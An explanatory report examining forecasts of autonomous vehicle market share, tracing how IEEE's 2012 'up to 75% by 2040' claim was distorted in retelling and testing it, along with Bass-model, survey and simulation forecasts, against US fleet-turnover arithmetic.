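# Forecasts of autonomous vehicle market share and the savings claimed for shared, electric, autonomous fleets

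## What do these forecasts measure?

Autonomous vehicles drive themselves with no human ready to take over, at least within set places and conditions. Since 2012, engineers, consultancies, think tanks and universities have forecast how much of road transport these vehicles will take, and by when. In an early forecast, members of IEEE, the engineers' professional association, expected as much as 75% of cars on the road to be autonomous by 2040. Others have tried to put a value on the change. The Rocky Mountain Institute, an American energy think tank, estimated that shared, electric, autonomous vehicles would save $1 trillion and one gigatonne (a billion tonnes) of CO2 a year. *Three Revolutions in Urban Transportation* (Fulton, Mason and Meroux, 2017) puts the worldwide saving at close to $5 trillion a year by 2050.

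These figures are hard to compare directly because forecasters count different things and also disagree about how fast the technology will come. Two forecasters who expect the same future can publish percentages that differ several-fold.

### Which vehicles count

Most forecasters use the six-level scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 a human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 1 system handles either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but the human still watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while a human stays available to take over on request. Level 4 needs no such human, but it works only within limits that the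 manufacturer sets, such as one city or certain weather. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a competent human could drive it. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US road safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

The important distinction for these forecasts is between Levels 3 and 4. Fulton and his co-authors count only Levels 4 and 5 as automation, because they expect people to change how they travel only once nobody has to drive. A robotaxi is a Level 4 or 5 vehicle that belongs to a fleet and carries paying passengers. Definitions of "autonomous" vary. Some people reserve the word for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US state laws start at Level 3, which is partly why SAE International avoids it.

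An SAE level describes the feature that is switched on, not the car. The same car can offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 for parking itself, so a count of "cars with Level 4 functions" may include cars that a human drives except when they park.

The measured market share of autonomous vehicles depends heavily on which level of automation is counted. *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 driver assistance, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. Driverless cars had almost no share. The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled that year, but only to about 8,000 vehicles.

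A single forecast can also contain several figures that could each be accurately quoted as "the share of self-driving cars in 2035". In 2023, market analysts at S&P Global Mobility expected Level 2 to become standard equipment on many cars. They expected fewer than 6% of the light vehicles sold in 2035 to have any Level 4 function, with parking as the main early use in private cars. They also expected robotaxi sales that year to be below 800,000, about 1% of a world market of some 90 million, and no sales of Level 5 cars.

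### Share of what?

Forecasters who agree on which vehicles count as autonomous can still calculate their share of different totals. Sales share is the percentage of new vehicles sold in a year that are autonomous. Fleet share is the percentage of all vehicles on the road that are autonomous. Mileage share is the percentage of all miles travelled that autonomous vehicles cover, whether occupied or empty.

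Fleet share trails sales share by many years because cars last a long time. *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), from S&P Global Mobility, reports 289 million light vehicles in operation in the United States, against just over 16 million new registrations in 2024. Owners scrap about 4.5% of the fleet a year. If every new car sold from tomorrow were autonomous, autonomous cars would make up between 5 and 6% of the fleet after a year. At that pace, the industry would need about 18 years to sell as many cars as Americans have now. *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), also shows slow turnover, with only 26% of vehicles under five years old in 2022 and another 26% fifteen or older.

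Sales tend to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) finds that earlier vehicle technologies normally took three to five decades to reach 90% of the fleet. Automatic transmissions needed about 50 years to saturate their market, and air bags needed 25 even with a federal mandate. On the steep part of such a curve, an error of a few years in the starting date can change the percentage for any given year by tens of points, which is one reason to be wary of a forecast that gives only one number and one date.

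Mileage share also differs from fleet share, because some vehicles drive farther than others. The FHWA reported 3.3 trillion vehicle-miles and 298 million registered vehicles for 2024, or about 11,000 miles per vehicle. A typical US taxi drives 40,000 to 70,000 miles a year, according to Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory. A robotaxi that works like a taxi therefore counts as one vehicle in the fleet but drives about four to six times as many miles as the average vehicle.

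A hypothetical town shows how much the three shares can differ. It has 10,000 vehicles and buys 600 new ones a year. Robotaxis went on sale there recently, and 150 of this year's new vehicles are robotaxis, bringing the town's total to 300. Each robotaxi drives 55,000 miles a year and each private car 11,000.

| What one counts | Autonomous | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vehicles sold this year | 150 | 600 | 25% |
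| Vehicles on the road | 300 | 10,000 | 3% |
| Miles driven this year | 16.5 million | 123.2 million | 13% |

All three percentages correctly describe the same town in the same year. If the autonomous vehicles were private cars driven 11,000 miles like the rest, their share of mileage would also drop to 3%. So the gap between fleet share and mileage share depends on who owns the vehicles.

Litman, unusually, publishes all three. For the 2050s he projects that autonomous vehicles will make up 40–60% of new sales and 20–40% of the fleet, and account for 30–50% of travel. He does not expect half of the fleet to be autonomous until 2060, fifteen years after half of new sales are. His travel shares are only slightly higher than his fleet shares, which fits his view that many households will own their autonomous cars. He also quotes a much bolder 2017 prediction by the think tank RethinkX that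 fleets of autonomous electric vehicles would serve 95% of US passenger miles by 2030, which does not mean that they would make up 95% of cars.

Litman complains that authors who write for investors concentrate on sales, while the people who plan roads and buses need to know about fleets and travel. Commercial forecasts partly support his complaint. S&P Global's *Autonomy Level Sales Forecast* (2026), for example, covers new vehicle sales at every SAE level from 2024 through 2037. Mileage share is the relevant figure for congestion, CO2 or road deaths, and forecasters often leave it out.

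### Forecast, scenario and potential

Authors also differ in how much they commit to. In a forecast, such as S&P's 6% for 2035, the author says what they think will happen, and anyone can check it when the year arrives.

A scenario is a statement of what would follow if certain conditions were met. The large savings in Fulton and colleagues' scenario depend on governments giving "unprecedented levels of policy support" to sharing, public transport, walking and cycling. If governments never give that support, the scenario will not have been proved wrong. A critic has to judge separately whether the consequences follow from the conditions and how likely the conditions are.

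A potential is an estimate of what would be possible at best. For example, Greenblatt and Saxena (2015), two Berkeley Lab researchers, calculated in *Autonomous taxis could greatly reduce greenhouse-gas emissions of US light-duty vehicles* that an electric autonomous taxi in 2030 could emit 87–94% less greenhouse gas per mile than a conventional car did when the study was published. Almost half of the saving comes from sending small taxis, with one or two seats, to people who travel alone or in pairs. They did not estimate how many such taxis there would be, but as an illustration they assumed that the taxis took 5% of US vehicle sales in 2030, about 800,000 vehicles, which would save 2.1 to 2.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year. That is less than 1/400 of a gigatonne. The total saving can be very small even when the reduction per mile is around 90%, so the percentage alone doesn't show how large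 the total would be.

These categories are hard to separate in practice. Litman observes that the optimistic studies often say autonomous vehicles "could" or "might" change everything, then present their conclusions with more certainty than those words justify.

### The terms behind the savings

Every claimed saving is the difference between an imagined future with the new vehicles and one without them, called the baseline scenario. A more pessimistic baseline therefore produces a bigger saving. For example, Greenblatt and Saxena's taxi emits 87–94% less than a conventional car of 2014, but only 63–82% less than the hybrid they expected people to be buying in 2030. Fulton and his co-authors say their own baseline, in which current trends continue to 2050, "may or may not be likely".

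The word "shared" causes confusion in this literature. Ride-hailing means ordering a ride by app, whether or not strangers share it. A pooled ride is one in which separate parties share a vehicle for at least part of the way. Many people call both "ride sharing", which Fulton and colleagues consider misleading. A fleet car that carries one passenger after another all day is shared in the sense that its passengers don't need to own it, and this can reduce the number of cars and parking spaces. But it reduces traffic only if people also travel together or travel less.

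The load factor is the average number of people in a vehicle per trip. It doesn't account for empty miles, which a fleet vehicle drives with no passenger aboard while it waits for a request or heads to a pickup. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) measures both for Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, using the records it files in California. Between August 2023 and December 2025, Waymo's vehicles carried about 1.4 passengers per trip and had a passenger aboard for about 54% of their miles. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.75 passengers per mile driven, compared with 1 person per mile for a private car carrying only its driver.

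Most of the savings calculations rest on some version of this arithmetic:

vehicle-miles = passenger-miles ÷ (load factor × share of miles with a passenger aboard)

CO2 = vehicle-miles × electricity per mile × grid carbon intensity

Passenger-miles measure the total distance people travel, so three people on a five-mile ride make 15 passenger-miles, in an example from Our World in Data (2025). At the Californian figures, a fleet must drive about 1,320 miles to provide 1,000 passenger-miles. With two people per trip and passengers aboard for 80% of the distance, it would need to drive only 625. Assuming the second pair of figures therefore roughly halves the forecast traffic and energy use, even without better batteries or software.

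Grid carbon intensity is the CO2 emitted per unit of electricity generated. A car that uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours per mile causes 120 grams of CO2 per mile on a grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 30 grams on a grid at 100. Much of the CO2 savings claimed for future electric fleets therefore depends on what power companies build.

Induced travel is the extra travel that occurs when travel becomes cheaper or easier, and it adds passenger-miles to the first line of the arithmetic. Someone who can work or sleep in the car may accept a longer commute, and someone who cannot drive may start making trips by car. Estimates of its size vary widely. A factsheet from the University of Michigan Center for Sustainable Systems (2026) lists possible increases of 4–60% in energy use from cheaper travel and up to 14% in vehicle use from new users. Induced travel would hardly affect the efficiency gains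 if energy use rose by 4%, but would cancel a good part of them if it rose by 60%.

Forecasts usually combine sharing, electrification and automation because each makes the others cheaper. The driver accounts for over half of the cost of an ordinary taxi service, by the IEA's estimate, so removing the driver could make hailed rides cheap enough for some people to give up their own cars. A fleet vehicle also covers a high mileage, which repays the higher price of an electric car sooner. If an electric car costs $10,000 more than a petrol one and saves 10 cents a mile, for example, a private owner who drives 12,000 miles a year recovers the difference in just over eight years, while a taxi fleet that drives each car 50,000 miles a year recovers it in two. Private cars stand idle more than 90% of the time, so a fleet that keeps its vehicles busy can also serve the same trips with fewer of them.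 The electric part of this reasoning has held up, and every commercial robotaxi now in service runs on batteries. Pooling fits much less well, because the lower fares that draw people to robotaxis also reduce the money they save by sharing a ride with a stranger.

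## Where did the estimate of 75% autonomous cars by 2040 come from?

The figure comes from a single sentence in an IEEE press release, *Look Ma, No Hands! Driverless Vehicles*, dated 5 September 2012. IEEE announced that "distinguished members" had chosen autonomous vehicles as the most promising form of intelligent transportation and expected them to account for "up to 75 percent of cars on the road" by 2040. The release is a few hundred words long and cites no study. At the time, Google was testing a fleet of self-driving Toyota Priuses, but nobody could buy a driverless car or a ride in one.

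### The reasoning in the release

IEEE quotes three academics. Alberto Broggi, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Parma, had directed a 2010 project in which two driverless vehicles travelled 8,000 miles from Parma to Shanghai. He argued that the need for infrastructure usually holds back new forms of transport, but that autonomous cars can use existing roads. Azim Eskandarian, who directed the Center for Intelligent Systems Research at George Washington University, described how traffic would flow once autonomous cars were in use.

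Only Jeffrey Miller, of the University of Alaska Anchorage, explained how people would come to adopt autonomous cars. He thought the largest barrier was that drivers and passengers hesitate to hand over control. Carmakers were already adding parking assistance, automatic braking and drowsiness warnings, and he expected such features to ease people into automation. He thought this would cause a "snowball effect of acceptance" over 28 years, and that driverless vehicles would dominate the road.

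Miller's account is plausible, but a snowball effect could lead to 40% by 2040 as easily as to 90%. None of the three men mentions 75% in the remarks that IEEE quotes. Miller was also more careful when he spoke to Doug Newcomb, who covered the forecast for Wired. He told Newcomb that by 2040 driverless vehicles would be widely accepted and "possibly" the dominant vehicles on the road.

IEEE leaves out most of what a reader would need to check the figure. It doesn't say how many members contributed, how it chose them or whether each of them gave a number. It describes no model of sales, prices or scrapping, names no country and gives no probability. It also never defines "autonomous", and SAE International had not yet published its levels of driving automation. Eskandarian had in mind a car in which no driver can intervene, while the features Miller listed only assist or warn the driver. Read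 strictly, "up to" makes 75% a ceiling, so any lower share in 2040 would be consistent with the forecast. "Cars on the road" most naturally means fleet share, but it could mean the cars that are moving at a given moment, which is closer to mileage share.

The members made several other predictions in the same release:

- Traffic lights and stop signs may become unnecessary once every car is driverless, because sensors, cameras and radars at intersections would control the flow (Broggi).
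- Autonomous and conventional cars would each have their own motorway lanes, and the autonomous ones would drive faster and closer together (Eskandarian).
- Speed limits of up to 100 miles per hour are "absolutely possible by 2040" (Broggi).
- Nobody would need a driving licence to use a fully autonomous car, just as nobody needs one to sit on a train (Eskandarian).
- Car sharing would spread, because a car could drop off one user and drive itself to the next.

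These claims don't fit together very well. Traffic lights can go only when all cars are driverless, and at 75% one car in four still has a driver who needs them. Broggi also argued that autonomous cars could do without infrastructure, but sensors at every intersection and separate lanes are infrastructure. He acknowledged part of this to Newcomb, saying that "autonomous cars alone will bring limited benefits" and that efficient traffic would also require vehicles to coordinate with each other.

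Broggi was developing the technology as well as studying it. According to IEEE's *Alberto Broggi*, he founded the driverless-technology company VisLab in 2009, and the chipmaker Ambarella bought it in 2015. IEEE introduced him in 2012 only as a professor and the director of the Shanghai trip. His shorter-range forecasts were too early. In *IEEE Experts Say Existing Intelligent Transportation Technologies Could Eliminate 90 Percent* (The Auto Channel, 2011), he expected vehicles like his to be ready for use outside cities within five to eight years, but no carmaker was selling a driverless car by 2019. In *How to accelerate the journey to L3 and L4 autonomous driving* (West, 2023), a podcast interview, he recalled that every discussion since the late 1990s had concluded that driverless cars would arrive in 10 or 25 years. He added, "As time passes, we understand that it's a really hard problem."

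### How "up to" and "members" disappeared

The original sentence gave 75% as an upper limit and attributed it to some of IEEE's members rather than to IEEE. Within a year, both qualifications had largely disappeared.

Newcomb's story, which survives as element14's *Why You Won't Need a Driver's License by 2040*, kept "up to" but credited the forecast to IEEE as a body. It also described Eskandarian's university centre as IEEE's. CNN republished the story on 18 September with a list of highlights at the top, which a forum user copied into *Big Brother is now driving you* (Witch Doctor 01, 2012). The first highlight is that 75% of cars "will be autonomous by 2040". Another quotes Miller on wide acceptance but leaves out his "possibly". In the trade magazine Design Engineering, *Driverless Cars to dominate by 2040, says IEEE* also has "up to" in the article but omits it from the 75% figure in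 the summary line above. Cobb (2012) mentioned the members in *By 2040 Autonomous Cars Forecast To Comprise 75 Percent of All Vehicles*, but turned their upper limit into "three out of four cars".

Other writers changed the claim as they repeated it. *M2M to drive mass adoption of driverless cars by 2040* (2012) applies the figure to cars "worldwide". The World, an American radio programme, reported that autonomous vehicles would "likely" reach 75%, though IEEE's members had not said how probable this was. Gardner Web's *60% of Cars to Be Connected to the Web by 2025* refers only to cars with "self-driving capability", which an owner might seldom use. By 2015 Carrier Management, an insurance trade journal, was writing of "an estimated 75 percent of all cars", as though someone had calculated the figure.

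Journalists don't deserve all of the blame, because IEEE also dropped the qualifiers. Its August 2013 press release, *The Need for High Speed*, refers to "IEEE's prediction" that 75% of cars would be autonomous by 2040, without "up to" or any mention of the members. This press release is also the closest IEEE came to defending the number. IEEE's members now expected 60% of cars to be connected to the internet by 2025, and IEEE thought this further justified the prediction because people would trust automation more as they came to rely on connected devices. Broggi expected lanes reserved for autonomous vehicles within five years. He also compared the change to smartphones, which had gone from novelty to necessity in six years. The comparison is weak because people replace their phones every few years, while cars stay on the road for well over a decade.

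### What the later surveys added

Writers sometimes cite a 2014 IEEE survey beside the 75% estimate as if it supported that estimate. IEEE (2014) questioned more than 200 people, from university students to specialists with over 20 years' experience. It surveyed attendees at its Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in Dearborn, Michigan, and, by email, members of its Intelligent Transportation Systems Society. People who attend a conference on intelligent vehicles are well informed about them, and probably also more hopeful than most.

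The organisers asked in what year carmakers would remove particular equipment from mass-produced cars. Most respondents expected mirrors, horns and emergency brakes to be removed by 2030, and steering wheels and pedals by 2035. They ranked legal liability, policymakers and consumer acceptance as bigger obstacles than cost, infrastructure or technology. IEEE reported that more than 75 percent of respondents thought all 50 US states would legalise driverless vehicles in the same period, but it reported no forecast of the share of cars that would be autonomous.

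The question about steering wheels was about new cars, but Carscoops, a car news site, took the answer to mean that "all cars will be autonomous in 2035". If the respondents were right, cars from the five model years 2036 to 2040 would have no steering wheels. At 16 million US sales a year, that is 80 million cars, or 28% of the present fleet. The autonomous share could reach 75% only if most of the earlier cars, built with steering wheels, were also autonomous.

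A second survey received 413 responses, 119 from members of the society and the rest from IEEE's social media followers. IEEE (2015) reported that 83.7% of the members expected driverless vehicles to be available by 2030, and that 61.6% of the followers expected them by 2025. Availability is much easier to achieve than a 75% share of cars, and a robotaxi service in one city might count as availability. About 92% of the members also thought that carmakers would introduce the technology gradually, which would make a high fleet share by 2040 harder to reach.

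IEEE seems never to have revised or withdrawn the 75% figure, which was the view of a few of its members. One of its magazines published a sceptical article, *The case against autonomous cars* (Olsen, 2020), but that too was only the view of a single contributor.

### Could the fleet turn over in time?

How long Americans keep their cars limits the share that can be autonomous by 2040, however the technology develops. Sales are unlikely to rise soon. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) puts this year's total at 16.1 million.

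The simplest version of the sum rounds S&P Global Mobility's count of the US fleet to 290 million, holds it there and lets every new car push out an old one:

1. From 2027 to 2040 there are 14 model years, and 14 × 16 million = 224 million new cars.
2. 224 million ÷ 290 million = 77% of the fleet.
3. Three quarters of the fleet is 217.5 million cars, and 217.5 ÷ 224 = 97%.

For 75% of cars to be autonomous by 2040, 97% of all cars sold from 2027 onwards would have to be autonomous. Model year 2027 cars are already on sale, and almost all of them need a driver. Each year of delay lowers the maximum possible autonomous share in 2040 by about 5.5 percentage points.

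| Every new car is autonomous from | Model years to 2040 | New cars | Highest possible fleet share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14 | 224 million | 77% |
| 2030 | 11 | 176 million | 61% |
| 2035 | 6 | 96 million | 33% |

A sudden switch to autonomous cars is unrealistic. If their share of sales rose in equal steps from 7% in 2027 to 100% in 2040, they would make up about 41% of the fleet by then. Even that change would be far faster than the adoption of earlier car technologies.

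Even the 77% is too high, because it assumes a fleet of constant size, which would require owners to scrap 16 million old cars a year. At the current rate of 4.5%, they scrap about 13 million. If they continued to scrap 13 million a year, the fleet would grow to roughly 330 million by 2040, and the 224 million new cars would be 67% of it. Some of the new cars would also crash or wear out before 2040.

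The ages of cars now on the road provide a separate check. According to the FHWA, 74% of vehicles were under fifteen years old in 2022. A car from model year 2027 will be about thirteen in 2040, so the share has to exclude fourteen-year-old cars too. S&P Global Mobility found that vehicles aged six to fourteen make up nearly 38% of the fleet, or about 4% for each year of age. If the 2040 fleet has a similar spread of ages, about 70% of it will be cars from 2027 or later. Under both corrections, the United States would miss 75% even if every new car sold from now on were autonomous.

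Fleet turnover was no such obstacle in 2012, because Americans had 28 model years before 2040, enough time to replace the whole fleet one and a half times. But the forecast implied that most new cars would be driverless by about the mid-2020s, which IEEE's members did not mention.

### What would loosen the result

If autonomous cars took half of all sales from 2027, far above S&P's forecast of under 6% for 2035, 112 million of them would be on the road after 14 years. That would be 39% of a fleet of 290 million. The share could rise from there to 75% in several ways, all of them difficult.

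If owners scrapped conventional cars early to buy autonomous ones, the industry would have to sell about 15.5 million autonomous cars a year on top of 8 million conventional ones, nearly 50% more cars in total than it sells now. But *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (Aftermarket Matters, 2026) reports that scrappage rates averaged about a fifth less between 2015 and 2025 than in the previous 15 years, which kept some 22 million extra vehicles in use. *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* (Kirchner, 2026) reports that new cars now cost over $52,000 on average and that the vehicles on American roads are older than ever. Slow replacement of old cars would be less of a limit in China, where the average car is less than seven years old (Carscoops, *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old*, 2026).

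Sharing could shrink the fleet by keeping each car in use more of the time, as Broggi suggested. The fleet would have to fall to about 149 million cars, roughly half of today's total, for 112 million autonomous cars to make up three quarters of it. But a robotaxi driven 55,000 miles a year covers in four years what an average private car covers in twenty, so many robotaxis sold around 2030 would not last until 2040.

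Retrofits would help without any new sales, since each one turns a conventional car into an autonomous one, but about 105 million would be necessary. Fitting sensors, computers and backup brakes to that many old cars of different makes seems unlikely. Updating the software in cars that already have the hardware would be much easier, and only that could add large numbers of cars sold before 2027 to the autonomous total.

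The easiest way to reach 75% is to count cars with driver assistance. If cars with Level 2 systems made up half of American sales in 2027, as they already do worldwide, and their share rose steadily to 100% by 2040, they would make up 58% of the fleet, not counting those already on the road. Including those, a total near 75% is quite possible. Someone could then claim in 2040 that the "self-driving capability" version of the prediction had come true, even though people were still driving most of the cars.

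### The same sum for miles

The answer changes if 75% refers to miles. Three quarters of the FHWA's annual total of 3.3 trillion miles is about 2.5 trillion. Road-safety figures for early 2026 fit the annual total. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports 16,750 deaths in six months at a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles, which works out at 1.64 trillion miles.

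If households own the autonomous cars and drive each one the average 11,000 miles, they need about 225 million of them, and the limit on turnover still applies. That limit eases a little if people drive newer cars more than old ones. If they drove newer cars a fifth more, for example, newer cars making up 70% of the fleet would cover about 74% of the miles.

Robotaxis could account for 75% of the miles driven with far fewer vehicles. If each drove 55,000 miles a year, 45 million robotaxis would cover 2.5 trillion miles while making up only about 16% of a fleet of today's size. But if they carried passengers for only 54% of their miles, as Waymo's did in California, they would account for only about 62% of the miles driven with someone travelling in the vehicle.

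Sales would still be very high because robotaxis wear out quickly. If each lasted five years, or 275,000 miles, operators would have to buy 9 million a year to keep 45 million in service. That is more than half of current annual car sales in the United States.

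## How do other forecasters arrive at a market share, and how have their answers moved?

IEEE's members published a number without a method, but most later forecasters use a method. Some ask experts for dates, some assume that autonomous cars will spread as older inventions did, and some fit a growth curve or simulate what households would buy. Others work out when a robotaxi ride will cost less than owning a car, or forecast sales one car model at a time. Their answers for 2030 to 2035 range from 4% of new cars to 95% of passenger miles. Forecasters who have published more than once have mostly lowered their figure or moved the date later.

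### Asking experts for dates

For *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*, Steven Underwood of the University of Michigan–Dearborn used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. His respondents were mainly engineers and researchers from the car industry, including attendees of a 2014 SAE conference. The university's Graham Sustainability Institute sponsored the study.

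The main results are dates of introduction but no market shares. Panel members tended to agree that automated motorway driving and shuttles for pedestrian zones would arrive within five years, by about 2019. They expected highly automated cars to reach city streets in about 10 years and driverless taxis to take at least 15, but they agreed much less about these two.

The panel expected the taxi to come last, but it came first. According to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles: Timeline and Roadmap Ahead* (2025), Phoenix already had a large robotaxi service in 2020. Part of the mismatch comes from how the taxi was defined. Underwood asked about one that could go to most places with nobody on board, which would be hard to build. Robotaxi companies avoided much of that difficulty by starting with a taxi that works in part of one city.

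The consultancy McKinsey has asked industry leaders similar questions three times. It reported the results in *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* (2021), *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* (2023) and *Where to next?*, which covers the newest survey, from 2025.

| Survey | Robotaxis at large scale | Level 4 in private cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 2024 or 2025 (motorways) |
| 2023 | 2030 | 2030 (cities) |
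| 2025 | 2030 | 2032 (cities) |

The private car that can drive itself through a city was seven years away in 2023 and still seven years away in 2025. Robotaxis have done better. Their date has barely moved since 2023, so large fleets are now only about five years off. (McKinsey now gives the 2023 answer as 2029, which would make it a slip of one year.)

The reasons experts give for delay have also changed. About 60% of respondents in the first two surveys called regulation the biggest bottleneck, but in 2025 the experts ranked high costs first. They also expect less automation in private cars than they did before. In 2023, 52% of experts expected the mass market to move to Level 3 or higher, and by 2025 only 39% did. The largest group, 49% of experts, now expects the mass market in 2035 to centre on "Level 2+", the industry's name for advanced driver assistance that still needs human supervision.

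McKinsey advises carmakers and surveys people whose companies are building the technology, so the dates it reports are more likely to be too early than too late. In 2021, start-ups, which depend most on investors' confidence, gave McKinsey earlier dates than established firms did.

To turn a date, such as "large scale in 2030", into a market share, a forecaster has to decide how quickly sales will grow afterwards, as the Rocky Mountain Institute did when it drew its own adoption curve. The next two methods are ways of choosing such a curve.

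### Borrowing the history of older inventions

Todd Litman, who publishes his forecasts through his own Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, also compares how much earlier vehicle technologies added to the price of a car. *Potential Implication of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Travel Behavior and System Modeling* (Sadat Lavasani Bozorg, 2016) reproduces the comparison from Litman's 2014 edition. Air bags, which were compulsory, cost only a few hundred dollars. Navigation systems, at about $500 and falling, took more than 30 years to reach probably 80% of the market. Hybrids cost about $5,000 extra and had only about 4% of the market.

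The cheap or compulsory technologies spread, but the hybrid, which was expensive and optional, did not. Autonomous driving has so far looked more like the hybrid, since it is costly and no government requires it. Litman therefore expected slow growth, but he has still had to lower his figures. In the 2014 edition he expected 80–100% of new cars to be autonomous in the 2050s, and by the 2026 edition he had lowered that to 40–60%. *Forecasting Americans' long-term adoption of connected and autonomous vehicle technologies* (Bansal and Kockelman, 2017) reports that in the 2015 edition he expected autonomous cars to make up half of sales, 30% of the fleet and 40% of travel by 2040. He now expects them to reach half of sales in about 2045.

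The method's accuracy depends on which earlier technology is used for comparison, since automatic transmissions took twice as long to spread as air bags. All of Litman's examples are also equipment that people get when they buy a car for themselves. A robotaxi company can put thousands of vehicles on the road without any household buying one, so these precedents are a better guide to private cars than to fleets.

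### Fitting a growth curve

The Bass model puts the same idea into an equation. Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published it in 1969 to forecast sales of new durable goods. He assumed that some buyers act on their own initiative or because of advertising, and that others wait until they see people around them using the product:

new buyers per year = (p + q × N ÷ m) × (m − N)

Here m is the market size, the number of people who will ever buy. N is the number who have bought so far, so m − N is the number still to come. The innovation parameter p is the fraction of these remaining people who would buy each year without any example to follow. The imitation parameter q measures how strongly existing buyers influence them. At the start N is zero and only p matters. As N grows, imitation takes over and sales accelerate, until so few potential buyers remain that sales fall again. Cumulative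 sales t years after launch follow an S-curve:

N(t) = m × (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Analysts usually estimate p, q and m from several years of sales. Autonomous cars had no sales, so Lavasani, Jin and Du (2016), in *Market Penetration Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned to earlier technologies. Lavasani's doctoral dissertation at Florida International University, cited above under his full surname, gives the working:

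- For q he took 0.34, the value that best fitted American sales of the Toyota Prius hybrid from 2001 to 2014.
- For p he chose 0.001 by judgement. Conventional cars had a value of 0.0002, mobile phones 0.0017, the internet 0.0067 and the Prius about 0.015, and he expected autonomous cars to start faster than the first and slower than the rest.
- For m he assumed that 75% of American households would eventually buy one autonomous car each, since about that proportion had taken up the internet. That makes 86.7 million cars.
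- He set the launch in 2025.

Sadat Lavasani Bozorg added terms for price and national income, and forecast cumulative sales of 1.3 million autonomous cars by 2030, 8 million by 2035 and 36 million by 2040, with the market reaching saturation in 2059. If none of those cars had been scrapped by 2040, the 36 million would equal about 12% of today's American fleet.

Without the extra terms, the equation gives 28.8 million by 2040. It is simple enough to show how much the result depends on the launch year and market size. The table below uses his values for p and q, and market sizes within the range he tested.

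| Launch year | m = 40% of households | m = 75% | m = 140% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15.3 million | 28.8 million | 53.7 million |
| 2030 | 3.7 million | 6.9 million | 13.0 million |
| 2035 | 0.6 million | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |

Cumulative sales by 2040 are proportional to the market size, m, but the launch year matters much more. A five-year delay cuts the total by three quarters, because 2040 then falls on the flat early part of the curve. No carmaker launched such a car for private buyers in 2025. If the launch comes in 2032, when McKinsey's experts now expect private Level 4 cars in cities, the 2040 total falls to 3.5 million, or little more than 1% of the fleet.

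The choice of p has an equally large effect. For a 2025 launch, the equation would give 9 million autonomous cars by 2040 if they caught on as slowly as the first cars did, and 78 million with the Prius's value of p. Earlier products can't establish the right value, because researchers disagree about p for those too. Sadat Lavasani Bozorg lists published estimates for electric, hybrid and gas-powered cars that range from 0.0016 to 0.12. One gives the Prius a p of 0.0016 and a q of 1.45, which implies few pioneers and strong imitation. His own fit for the Prius implies about ten times as many pioneers and much weaker imitation.

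His version is also oddly insensitive to price. When he raised the extra cost of an autonomous car from $10,000 to $30,000, the curve moved by only a year. He treats this as a limitation of the model, and it is a serious one because the price of autonomous cars is one of the main uncertainties.

### Simulating what households would buy

Bansal and Kockelman, of the University of Texas at Austin, start their forecast from price. In June 2015, in a study funded by the Texas Department of Transportation, they surveyed Americans about the cars they owned, their plans to buy or sell, and how much they would pay for various kinds of automation. They discarded responses from people who had rushed through the questions and weighted the remaining 2,167 to match the national population.

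They used an older NHTSA scale on which Level 4 means full self-driving. Almost 59% of respondents would pay nothing for it. The others would pay a little over $14,000 on average, but Bansal and Kockelman put the price at $40,000 in 2015, relying on experts' opinions. Their simulation then goes through the same steps for every year to 2045:

1. The computer decides at random whether each household buys a vehicle, sells one, replaces one, adds equipment or does nothing. The odds depend on things like the respondent's age, the number of cars at home and whether the respondent drives to work alone.
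2. If the household buys a vehicle, the computer draws whether it is new or used. Owners cannot add Level 4 to a used car.
3. If the car is new and the household would pay at least that year's price for Level 4, the car gets it.
4. The price falls, the amounts people would pay may rise, and the next year begins.

The result is a fleet share, covering vehicles that households own. These are the Level 4 shares for 2045 in the six scenarios that also include expected safety regulations:

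| Amount people would pay | Price falls 5% a year | Price falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 24.8% | 43.4% |
| Rises 5% a year | 43.2% | 70.7% |
| Rises 10% a year | 59.7% | 87.2% |

The range from about 25% to 87% comes entirely from two annual rates that the researchers chose, one for how fast the price falls and one for how fast the amount people would pay rises. Small differences in such rates become large over 30 years. At 5% a year the price falls from $40,000 to about $8,600, and at 10% it falls to about $1,700. Someone who would pay $14,000 in 2015 would pay about $244,000 after 30 annual rises of 10%, far more than the price. That assumption means that nearly every household can afford Level 4 long before 2045, and after that only the slow turnover of the fleet holds the share down.

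The forecasts also depend on assumptions about the people who refused to pay anything. In one scenario they keep refusing, and even with prices falling 10% a year, Level 4 reaches only 43% of vehicles, close to the 41% of respondents who would pay something. In the scenarios above, Bansal and Kockelman instead assume that each refuser would pay a small amount. This makes hardly any difference if the amounts stay fixed, but if they grow by 10% a year, the refusers eventually become customers. So the highest forecasts depend on most of the public changing its mind. That could happen once people have ridden in autonomous cars, but we can't judge how likely it is from a 2015 survey.

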